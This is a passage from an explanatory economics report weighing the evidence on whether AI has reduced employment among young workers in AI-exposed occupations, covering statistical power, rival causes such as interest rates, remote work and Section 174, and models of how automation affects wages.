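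A comparison of firms' total employment could also easily miss a decline among young, exposed workers. If these workers made up about 4 percent of a firm's staff, as they do in the ADP sample, losing 11 percent of them would reduce its total staff by less than half a percent.

### Moving up the age groups

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the ADP figures every month, treats particular groups of workers as a possible leading indicator for the wider economy. That would be right only if other workers later followed the same pattern as those aged 22 to 25. Workers aged 26 to 30 show faint signs of doing so. Their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has declined relative to the least exposed by about 7 percentage points at firms with records since 2021, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points at firms with records since 2018.

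But some of the employment gap would spread to older groups even if AI did no further damage. A person who failed to get an exposed job at 24 in 2023 turned 27 in 2026. Unless she has since gotten one, she is now missing from the count of exposed workers in the next age group.

An employment gap among workers aged 35 and over would be much more informative. People who were 25 when ChatGPT came out will not reach 35 until about 2032. If employment of exposed workers in their late thirties and forties fell behind before then, reduced hiring of beginners could not explain it, and the most likely reason would be that employers needed fewer experienced workers. In June 2026 there was no sign of this.

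## Studies that find no effect, and what they could have detected

The decline in exposed jobs shows up mainly in studies of young workers. Studies of the whole workforce have mostly found no effect. A null result like this can mean either that there is no effect or that the effect is too small for the data to show. To tell which is more likely, we need to know the smallest effect each study could have detected.

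### Statistical power

The power of a study is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size really exists. A survey estimate varies by chance, because a different sample would have given a slightly different answer, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. By convention, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly that large, chance will push the estimate below the bar about half the time. For a study to have 80 percent power, which researchers usually consider adequate, the effect has to be bigger:

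smallest reliably detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

If AI raises unemployment among bookkeepers by 1 percentage point, a survey with a standard error of 0.5 points has only about an even chance of detecting the rise. A standard error of 0.25 points would make detection almost certain, but it requires four times as many respondents, which is why small groups are so hard to study.

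### The mix of occupations

The widest search for an effect comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, whose researchers describe it in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. The researchers measured how much the occupational mix changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, then compared this with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. (Brookings dates the start of those two eras to 1984 and 1996.)

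An index of this kind usually adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment and divides by two:

index = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

Say 30 percent of an economy's workers are bookkeepers, 30 percent are cooks and 40 percent are nurses. If the shares become 27, 31 and 42 percent, the changes add up to 6 points and the index is half that, or 3. This means 3 percent of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

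The Yale researchers found that the mix of jobs had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's launch than in the two earlier periods, but that this acceleration began before the launch. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely moved, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not risen. The lab's October 14, 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

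The researchers say their method could miss a small effect on the labor market but not a large one. In the ADP figures, for example, the jobs that young workers lost in exposed occupations came to just under half a percent of the total. Even if all those jobs had moved to other occupations, the index would have risen by only about half a point in three and a half years. If employers had given the jobs to older workers in the same occupations, the index would not have risen at all.

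Computers and the internet took decades to change the workplace, so AI could match their early pace and still change the economy a great deal later. The historical comparison does count against the idea that AI had already begun to displace workers much faster than earlier technologies did.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

People who lose their jobs and look for new ones should show up in the unemployment figures. SIEPR sorted occupations into fifths using an AI exposure score by Felten and colleagues and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The job market therefore appears to be weakening for everyone.

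SIEPR's figures update an analysis by EIG, which compared 2022 with early 2025. EIG found that unemployment had risen by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points in the least exposed, a difference of 0.64 points in favor of exposed workers. About a year later, the difference was only 0.08 points. The narrowing could be an early effect of AI, since the tools improved a lot in the meantime, but a change of about half a point could also easily be noise.

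Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used the monthly household survey to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30 percent who had none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of around 1 percentage point.

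That figure comes from the width of the confidence interval, so it probably corresponds to 1.96 standard errors, a difference the study would have had only an even chance of detecting. To have an 80 percent chance of detection, the difference would have to be about 1.4 percentage points. A quarter of the US labor force is about 43 million people, so AI could have put some 600,000 of them out of work and the study would still have had a one-in-five chance of missing the effect.

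Larger effects would be easy to detect. Massenkoff and McCrory's method would clearly show what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers," in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3 to 6 percent, just as national unemployment doubled between 2007 and 2009. If employers laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, unemployment would rise to 43 percent in the exposed quarter and from 4 to 13 percent nationally. The data rule out anything of this kind so far.

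Whatever the sample size, comparisons between occupations can't detect an effect that is equal in every occupation, and neither can the employment gap in the ADP data. The comparisons also leave out people who have never had a job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked and can't find a programming job is therefore in neither group, even though AI seems most likely to affect people like her.

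### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoid this problem by studying graduates regardless of occupation. They used the household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer studying. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market and the group's unemployment rate is nearly 2 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

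They chose 2026 because they think it may be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough for graduates to feel it. Their rate for that summer was 7.3 percent, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026), compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024. (SIEPR cites a lower figure from the New York Fed, 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Much of the difference in level is probably seasonal.)

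Fairlie and Wu also compared the change in young graduates' unemployment with the changes among older graduates and among people of the same age without degrees, so that a general weakening of the job market would cancel out. Neither comparison showed a significant difference. They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where people can work remotely.

The sample size alone is enough for a rough estimate of how big a rise the survey could have missed. The survey covers 44,000 to 51,000 employed people a month. If the age mix resembles that of the ADP data, about 3,500 of them are aged 22 to 25. If three in ten of those have a degree and have finished studying, the sample includes about 1,000 graduates a month, or 3,000 interviews in a summer.

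With unemployment at 7.3 percent, 3,000 independent interviews would give a standard error of 0.47 percentage points. But the survey interviews most people in several consecutive months and selects households in clusters, so the interviews are not independent. If this doubles the variance, as seems about right, the standard error for one summer is 0.67 points. It is 0.95 points for the difference between two summers and 0.75 points for the difference between one summer and the average of the previous four.

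The smallest rise that can be reliably detected in 2026 is then 2.8 × 0.95 = 2.7 points compared with a single earlier summer, and 2.8 × 0.75 = 2.1 points compared with the four-year average. The next table gives the chance of a significant result for rises of other sizes, using the four-year average.

| True rise in graduate unemployment | Chance that the survey shows a significant rise |
|---|---|
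| 0.5 points | 10% |
| 1 point | 27% |
| 1.5 points | 52% |
| 2 points | 76% |
| 3 points | 98% |

These odds are probably a little too high, because they ignore normal year-to-year changes in the economy. Comparing graduates with another group removes some of that variation but adds the other group's sampling error. On the same assumptions, the 1-point rise between the summers of 2022 and 2026 has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so it is consistent with anything from a small fall to a rise of almost 3 points.

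Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against the surge in graduate unemployment that some executives predicted for 2026, but weak evidence against an effect of 1 percentage point, or about 35,000 people. In the ADP sample, total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2 percent. If graduate employment had fallen by the same share, and everyone left without a job had kept looking for one, the graduate unemployment rate would have risen by about 1.9 points, slightly less than the survey could reliably detect.

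Many large employers make offers to students in the autumn before they graduate, so the 2026 figures partly reflect hiring decisions made in 2025.

### A shrinking survey

All of these studies rely on the same household survey, whose response rate fell from about nine in ten selected households in the early 2010s to about two in three by 2025. For the same number of selected households, that makes the sample a quarter smaller and every standard error about 15 percent larger.

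The bigger worry is that people who respond may differ from people who don't. Statisticians give more weight to groups that respond less, such as young men, but this only helps if the young men who answer are as likely to be unemployed as those who don't. The survey also samples addresses and doesn't follow people who move. New graduates move a lot, often for a job or because they failed to find one, so it is hard to say whether this makes their measured unemployment rate too high or too low.

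The United States also has no official unemployment rate for October 2025, because the federal government shutdown stopped interviewers from carrying out that month's survey. A fourth-quarter figure for 2025 therefore rests on two months of data instead of three.

Splitting the sample makes effects even harder to detect. Dividing 3,500 young workers into fifths leaves about 700 in each group, and a monthly unemployment rate based on 700 people has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, even before adjusting for clustering.

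### Danish workers

Denmark has much better records, which let the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard link workers' answers about their use of AI chatbots to administrative data on their jobs and pay. Their study covered 25,000 employees and 7,000 firms in 2023 and 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). SIEPR reports that AI changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings.

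This null result is stronger than the American ones in some ways. It is based on who used AI, which avoids the errors in exposure scores, and on administrative pay records, which are more reliable than people's memories. Danish employers can also dismiss staff fairly easily, so strict job protection, which complicates the French evidence, is unlikely to explain why the study found no effect.

But a survey of employed people can provide little evidence about people whom firms never hired. If a Danish bank used AI to do the work of three junior analysts it would otherwise have hired, its existing analysts might keep the same hours and pay. The results also reflect the effects of chatbots from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks alone.

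### What firms report

Firms know about hiring plans that household surveys can't record. SIEPR reports that only 5 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's business survey say AI has affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Similarly, 80 percent of executives in the Atlanta Fed survey described earlier saw no change in headcount or productivity.

Total employment can change even when as many firms report gains as losses. Suppose 25 of every 1,000 firms report a gain and 25 report a loss. If the gains are shops that each took on one person, and one of the losses is a bank that cut 500 jobs, total employment falls. The Census figures count a shop and a bank equally, and large firms are more likely to use AI.

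Brookings warns against relying on companies' own statements about AI, because executives are under pressure to show that they are using it. That pressure is a good reason to doubt layoff announcements that blame AI, but it makes the null result more believable, since most of these executives reported no effect despite it. Still, they may not notice small changes. If a firm with 200 employees hires four graduates instead of five, its executives may never connect the difference with AI.

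### How hiring can fall without unemployment rising

The null results are easier to reconcile with a decline among young workers once we look at how people move in and out of unemployment. If s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job, the unemployment rate settles at roughly:

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

If the monthly separation rate s is 1 percent and the monthly job-finding rate f is 24 percent, the unemployment rate settles at 4 percent. If both fall by a quarter, to 0.75 and 18 percent, unemployment stays at 4 percent, but the average job search lasts about five and a half months instead of four. Both hiring and separations have fallen in the United States since 2022, so a steady unemployment rate is a poor measure of how hard it is to get hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly suggests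 that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a hint of this in the same survey that showed no rise in unemployment. They counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate stayed at about 2 percent for occupations with no exposure, but from 2024 it dropped by about half a percentage point for the most exposed ones. On average since ChatGPT's release, young people have been 14 percent less likely to start an exposed job than in 2022. There was no such drop among workers over 25. The result is barely statistically significant, and surveys can miscount job changes, since a respondent who describes the same job differently from one month to the next can look like a new hire.

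People who miss out on an exposed job also don't necessarily become unemployed. Take 100 graduates, of whom 60 have exposed jobs, 33 have other jobs and 7 are unemployed. Suppose there are only 50 exposed jobs instead. Of the ten people who miss out, six find other work, two go back to college, one gives up looking and one keeps looking. Employment in exposed jobs has fallen by 17 percent, but the unemployment rate has risen by only 1.2 percentage points, from 7 percent to 8.2 percent (8 people out of a labor force of 97). The survey would have little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting that increase.

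To count some of the graduates who give up looking for work, Fairlie and Wu included those who want a job but aren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed." This raised the unemployment rate by nearly 2 points, but the broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026. So there is no sign that large numbers of graduates have stopped looking. However, their sample excludes students, so it would miss graduates who responded to a bad job market by starting a master's degree.

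There is better evidence that graduates are ending up in other jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If those majors accounted for a fifth of graduates, employment would fall by 1 point across all graduates, which Fairlie and Wu's data would probably not show. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* notes that computer science majors now have one of the highest unemployment rates among graduates, alongside anthropology and art history majors.

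Graduates who take other jobs can also affect the group they are compared with. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees. It takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause, because young people without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. That inference is reasonable, but a graduate who can't find office work may take a shop job that would otherwise have gone to someone without a degree. Unemployment would then rise in both groups, and comparing them would hide part of AI's effect.

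The remaining difference is scale. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, finds that employment has fallen more in exposed occupations only among younger workers, and that the effect on total unemployment is slight. The ADP figures also show a small effect, a net loss of about 6,700 jobs among young workers in a sample of 4.6 million. A proportional loss across the whole economy would be about 240,000 jobs over three and a half years, far less than the 650,000 by which the household survey's employment figure has to change in a single month to be statistically significant.

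## Separating AI from other causes

Several things besides AI changed for young office workers after 2021. Interest rates rose steeply, technology companies ended a hiring boom, much office work stayed remote, and a tax rule made programmers more expensive to employ. Any of these could have opened a gap between AI-exposed jobs and others. To estimate AI's share of the gap, researchers have to work out what would have happened without AI.

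### Difference-in-differences

Most of the employment studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which needs only four numbers in its simplest form. Suppose a city had 200 young bookkeepers and 100 young cooks before ChatGPT came out.

| | Before | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young bookkeepers | 200 | 180 | −10% |
| Young cooks | 100 | 110 | +10% |

The 10 percent fall among bookkeepers reflects everything that affected them in those three years. Subtracting the cooks' 10 percent rise removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a growing population, and leaves an estimated effect of −20 percentage points.

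That estimate is right only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe a 2026 without AI, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. If bookkeepers had already been losing 3 points a year relative to cooks, that earlier trend would account for about 9 of the 20 points. Parallel movement beforehand supports the assumption but can't rule out a second shock that arrived at about the same time as AI and also hit bookkeepers harder.

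### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make expansion more expensive, so firms planning to grow stop hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that the rate increases are the most plausible explanation for the decline among exposed young workers. They found that job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as rates began to rise. About 38 percent of workers in that fifth are in information, finance or professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

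Higher rates could explain why only young workers fell behind, because a general cut in hiring shrinks the youngest group first. Iscenko and Curto Millet give the extreme example of an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. At the end of the year there are no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. Every older group is as large as before, because younger colleagues have aged into it.

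In reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used estimates by the economist Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. The jobs most exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. However, the estimates come from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, and they don't distinguish workers by age. They could easily miss how higher rates affected young people's job prospects at a software company in 2022.

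Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* traces how each industry's employment responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy. It attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025 to these changes.

Frank and colleagues, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, find a larger role for interest rates. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment by occupation, state and month. Risk in exposed occupations appears to rise a lot after ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappears once the model allows interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others. However, rates rose once and stayed high for most of the period, so the months with high rates are largely the same as the months after ChatGPT, which leaves little data for separating the two effects. The records also omit graduates who never got a first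 job.

Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. A study of all job ads on the Swedish public employment service's website, described in ProMarket, found little evidence that ChatGPT reduced postings. Higher rates probably explain a good part of the early drop in hiring. They are a much weaker explanation for what happened in 2025 and 2026, after rates began to fall.

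### The end of the pandemic boom

Employment in US technology industries grew roughly in line with the rest of the private sector from 2007 to 2019, then rose sharply in the early 2020s, according to EPI. A company that has hired too many people can respond by hiring almost nobody for a while, which most hurts people starting their careers.

If this were the main cause, excluding the technology sector should remove most of the gap in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their estimate hardly changed when they left out computer occupations and became only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms.

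The pandemic also raised relative employment in other exposed occupations, because people could do much of the work from home while restaurants and shops were closed. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The remaining 17 points took it well below its 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal can't explain.

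Overhiring in 2021 may have reduced firms' need for beginners over the next few years, since a firm with too many 23-year-olds in 2021 had too many 27-year-olds in 2025. But the surplus should shrink as people leave, and the gap was still growing in 2026.

### Remote work

Remote work makes it harder for managers to supervise beginners and for beginners to learn from colleagues. One study found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3 percent more feedback. A firm whose staff work from home might therefore prefer experienced people, with or without AI.

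*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) compares exposure to remote work and exposure to AI as predictors of junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The two exposures largely overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When each is modeled separately, an increase of two standard deviations in exposure predicts a drop of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior by 2025. When both are in the same model, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

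Among firms with a similar mix of occupations, those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors. This comparison is better evidence than an exposure score because it uses what employers actually did, though firms that offer remote work may differ in other ways too.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from the ADP data. Controlling for the same measure of remote work reduces their estimate only from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. Exposed young workers also lost ground in occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement may come from the data, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls while Lambert and Schindler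 used résumés and online profiles. The teams also defined "junior" differently, the first by age and the second by position and work history.

When two causes overlap this much, estimates tend to attribute the effects of both to the one that researchers measure more accurately. Lambert and Schindler's simulations suggest that this could explain their result only if AI exposure were measured implausibly badly. Yet scores based on AI conversations correlate at no more than 0.41 with workers' own reports of using AI, so large measurement errors are hard to dismiss.

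Remote work may also have made AI easier to adopt. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economist David Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks. If so, controlling for remote work also removes part of AI's effect.

### The tax on software development

From 2022, a tax rule known as Section 174 made US firms deduct programmers' salaries over several years instead of all at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?* gives the example of a company that takes in $1 million a year and spends all of it on five engineers. In 2021 its taxable profit would be zero. In 2022 it could deduct only 10 percent of the salaries, so it would owe tax on $900,000 even though it had no money left over. At the federal rate of 21 percent, the bill would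 be $189,000, nearly the cost of one engineer.

The extra tax is temporary for a company of constant size. As deductions from earlier years accumulate, its taxable profit falls by $200,000 a year and reaches zero in the sixth year. A growing company keeps paying extra, so the rule makes hiring more expensive.

Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) compared companies that the rule reached at different times because their financial years ended on different dates. Affected companies' cash tax rates rose by 9.6 to 10.9 percentage points, and research spending fell by an estimated $18 billion in the first year. The shock was serious, but it can't explain much of the decline in other AI-exposed occupations, such as customer service.

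The rule's repeal provides another test. Britton (2025) reports in *What will be the impact of Section 174 in 2026?* that companies can again deduct domestic research costs immediately for tax years beginning after December 31, 2024. The repeal may have contributed to the recent recovery in postings for software developers, but the wider gap among young workers kept growing.

### More graduates, and jobs abroad

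More graduates looking for the same jobs could raise graduate unemployment without any change in demand from employers. But it doesn't explain a fall in employment, because employers with more applicants should be able to pay less and hire more people. In the ADP data, occupations exposed to AI employ fewer young people, and starting pay shows no clear relationship with exposure.

Graduates may be less well prepared because the pandemic disrupted their education. This explanation is harder to dismiss, since controlling for education halves the main ADP estimate. However, Frank and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks AI can do found work faster than others, which counts against the idea that AI had made their training worthless. The effect was very small, and the course descriptions dated from 2017 or earlier.

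Offshoring has received much less study. A job that someone can do from home in Ohio can often be done from India for less money, and firms that learned to manage remote staff may have moved such jobs abroad. The main evidence against this explanation is again the decline in exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely. That evidence is thin, because very few such jobs are in the most exposed fifth, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to combine the top two fifths to study them. A better test would check whether the same companies were hiring more beginners abroad.

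### When the decline began

The date of the decline depends on which data researchers use and which jobs they compare. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith used the same exposure score and source of postings as the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, but they compared occupations within each industry. This removes the effect of any slump that hits a whole industry, such as one caused by interest rates. They studied Texas and found similar results for the whole country.

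| Study | What weakened in exposed jobs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty Street Economics | Postings, compared across the economy | Before 2022; stable after 2023 |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Postings | From spring 2022 |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment risk | From early 2022; roughly stable after ChatGPT |
| Frank and colleagues | Graduates' entry into exposed jobs | Classes of 2021 and 2022, starting months before ChatGPT |
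| *You’re (not) Hired* | Hires aged 22 to 24 | Immediately after ChatGPT, with some earlier shifts |
| Dodini and Smith | Postings, compared within industries | After ChatGPT: 5% by late 2023, 8% by early 2025 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment aged 22 to 25, compared within firms | Notable from 2024 |

(Dodini and Smith's percentages are for occupations that differ by 10 percentage points in the share of tasks AI can automate.)

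The timing of the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers replaced entry-level workers soon after ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that, for young software developers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline recorded in the 2025 ADP data had happened by June 2023. Firms had been able to build OpenAI's chatbot models into their own software only since March of that year, and ChatGPT's corporate version came out in August.

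The dates are also compatible with a slower process, in which interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom opened the gap and AI began to widen it in about 2024, when the models were much better and more firms used them. If this is right, AI caused only part of the 19 percent gap. This explanation is harder to refute because it allows for a decline at almost any earlier date, but it implies that the gap should keep growing after the other causes fade.

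In the aging example, the 22-year-olds not hired during a one-year freeze in 2022 and 2023 would be missing from the youngest group until they turned 26. That group would stay a quarter too small for four years and recover in 2027. A short freeze could therefore explain why the gap has lasted, but not why it grew from 15 to 19 percent in the year to June 2026. For the gap to grow, employers must still have been hiring too few young people into exposed jobs to replace those who left or turned 26.

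A long hiring freeze across the whole economy could also produce this gap, because jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree and so depend more on hiring people over 21. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

### The remaining case for AI

The widening gap is the best evidence that interest rates are not the only cause. In the ADP data, declines are also largest where people use AI to automate tasks, and this pattern is only slightly weaker with newer usage data, released between September 2025 and April 2026.

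Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates, education and remote work don't predict this pattern. That is mostly fair, but Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens and colleagues as showing that workers whose tasks are easy to automate lose more when rates rise. Young workers also do worse than older ones in ordinary downturns. Either pattern alone could have a cause other than AI, but it is harder to find one that would produce both patterns and sustain them for nearly three years after rates stopped rising.

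The next table shows how much each control reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018.

| Control | Estimated gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 |
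| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | −8.0 |

The last estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is consistent with anything from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3. This range covers only sampling error. The estimate could also be off because the degree control removes part of AI's own effect, or because some other cause is missing from the list.

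### Anticipation and spillovers

Employers can respond to AI before they adopt it. Suppose the bookkeeping firm starts with 100 employees, leaves five vacancies unfilled because it expects to buy an AI system next year, and cuts another seven jobs after buying it. AI has reduced its staff by 12 percent, but a study that starts on the day of the purchase would measure a fall from 95 to 88, or about 7 percent. The earlier fall from 100 to 95 would also look like a pre-trend, a decline that began before the firm adopted AI, so a careful researcher might conclude that AI was not responsible.

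Firms in the New York Fed's regional surveys expected AI to lead to more layoffs and less hiring, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). But in an experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, when researchers showed employers evidence of what AI could do, the employers raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate without changing their hiring plans. Anticipation of AI also can't plausibly explain the drop in job postings in spring 2022, when few employers had any idea ChatGPT was coming.

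Comparisons also overstate job losses from AI when people who miss out on exposed jobs move into the comparison group. In the example of the bookkeepers and cooks, suppose AI caused all 20 bookkeeping job losses, and the ten extra cooks would otherwise have been bookkeepers. The true effect on bookkeeping employment is −10 percent, but difference-in-differences gives −20 percentage points.

Comparing firms has a similar problem. Say two accounting firms have 100 employees each. One adopts AI, wins clients from the other and grows to 110 employees, while its rival shrinks to 80. Comparing the two suggests that AI raised the adopter's employment growth by 30 percentage points, although together they lost ten jobs. The growth in employment at firms that buy AI could partly reflect business taken from rivals.

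### What would settle it

Separating AI from other causes requires records of which firms adopted AI and when, linked to records of everyone they employ. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), a Danish study, comes closest to this. It rules out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Young workers in exposed occupations fared worse in Denmark too, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the changes at each firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged AI use. This is some of the strongest evidence that another cause can produce the same pattern, though it doesn't cover the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 and could miss cuts that firms made in anticipation of AI.

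An American project may soon provide something similar. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues are linking surveys of firms' AI use to tax records of workers' pay. In their early results, which use surveys from 2022 and 2023, exposed workers gained relative to others. They had not yet linked the surveys from 2024 and 2025.

Even with perfect records, comparisons between firms could mislead because firms choose when to adopt AI. A supplier with more customers than it can serve could avoid this problem by running an experiment, drawing lots to decide which firms get its AI system this year and which get it next year. Interest rates, taxes and remote work would then affect both groups equally on average, and monthly payroll records would show whether the first group hired fewer beginners. To detect spillovers, the supplier could also enroll most firms in some cities and few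 in others, then compare the firms still waiting across cities. Those firms might freeze hiring in anticipation, so the experiment would need a third group that hadn't been promised anything.

The experiment would need about 1,000 firms in each group to reliably detect a 5 percent effect if the number of exposed young workers at a typical firm varies by 40 percent a year for unrelated reasons. It would also need at least a year of payroll data, and by then the AI system it tested would be out of date.

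## Wages and labor's share of income

An employer who needs less labor can hire fewer people or pay lower wages. Most of the evidence so far concerns hiring. Wages are harder to interpret because automation can raise or lower them.

### Why automation can raise or lower pay

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, divide production into tasks that people or machines do. When machines take over a task, the workers who did it compete for the remaining ones, which pushes pay down (the displacement effect). But automation also makes production cheaper, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks machines can't do, which pushes pay up. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, calls this the productivity effect. Pay tends to rise if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement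 effect and to fall if it is smaller.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm spends $1,000 a week on wages for recording invoices. An AI system that does the job for $950 a week displaces as much labor as one that does it for $50, but it saves the firm only $50 a week instead of $950. The firm or its customers can spend the savings on other work. AI that is barely cheaper than people may then be worse for wages than AI that is far cheaper, as long as plenty of other work still needs people.

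New kinds of work also raise the demand for labor. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks that suit people always increase labor's share of output, and automation always reduces it, even when wages rise. They attribute the slow growth of employment in the three decades before 2019 to fewer new tasks, slower productivity growth and faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing.

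### When machines can do most tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages as automation advances to the point where machines can do every task. In their model, wages rise with automation as long as there are enough machines per worker for the share of tasks that machines can do. If automation gets too far ahead of the supply of machines, wages fall.

In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital per unit of labor, and tasks are poor substitutes for each other (σ = 0.2). Their formulas give these results, with output and pay both set to 1 before any automation.

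| Tasks automated | Output | Pay | Labor's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this example, pay rises almost sevenfold, then falls 85 percent while machines take over another 9 percent of tasks. By the end, so few tasks require a person that some people have to do the same work as machines, and they earn what a machine earns. Labor's share starts to fall while pay is still rising, so it would give the earlier warning here. But the example is very simplified, since labor's share starts at 100 percent and nobody builds more machines as automation advances.

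Building machines helps workers because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore describe pay as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. With their simulation settings, if some tasks always remain too hard for machines, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year eventually makes pay grow by 2 percent a year. Pay grows fastest, at 18 percent a year, when firms automate 9 percent of the remaining tasks annually. If firms automate more than 18 percent a year, investment can't keep up and pay collapses.

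Between those last two rates, pay keeps growing but more slowly than output. For example, if firms automate 12 percent of the remaining tasks a year, the formulas imply that output eventually grows 18 percent a year and pay 12 percent. Labor's share then shrinks toward zero even though pay keeps rising.

The timing of a fall in pay varies just as much. If AI can do every task within five years, pay collapses after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Pay collapses at first, then starts growing again around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labor scarce. Even if automation continues at its traditional pace, pay peaks after about ten years if a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals.

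### Pay in exposed jobs

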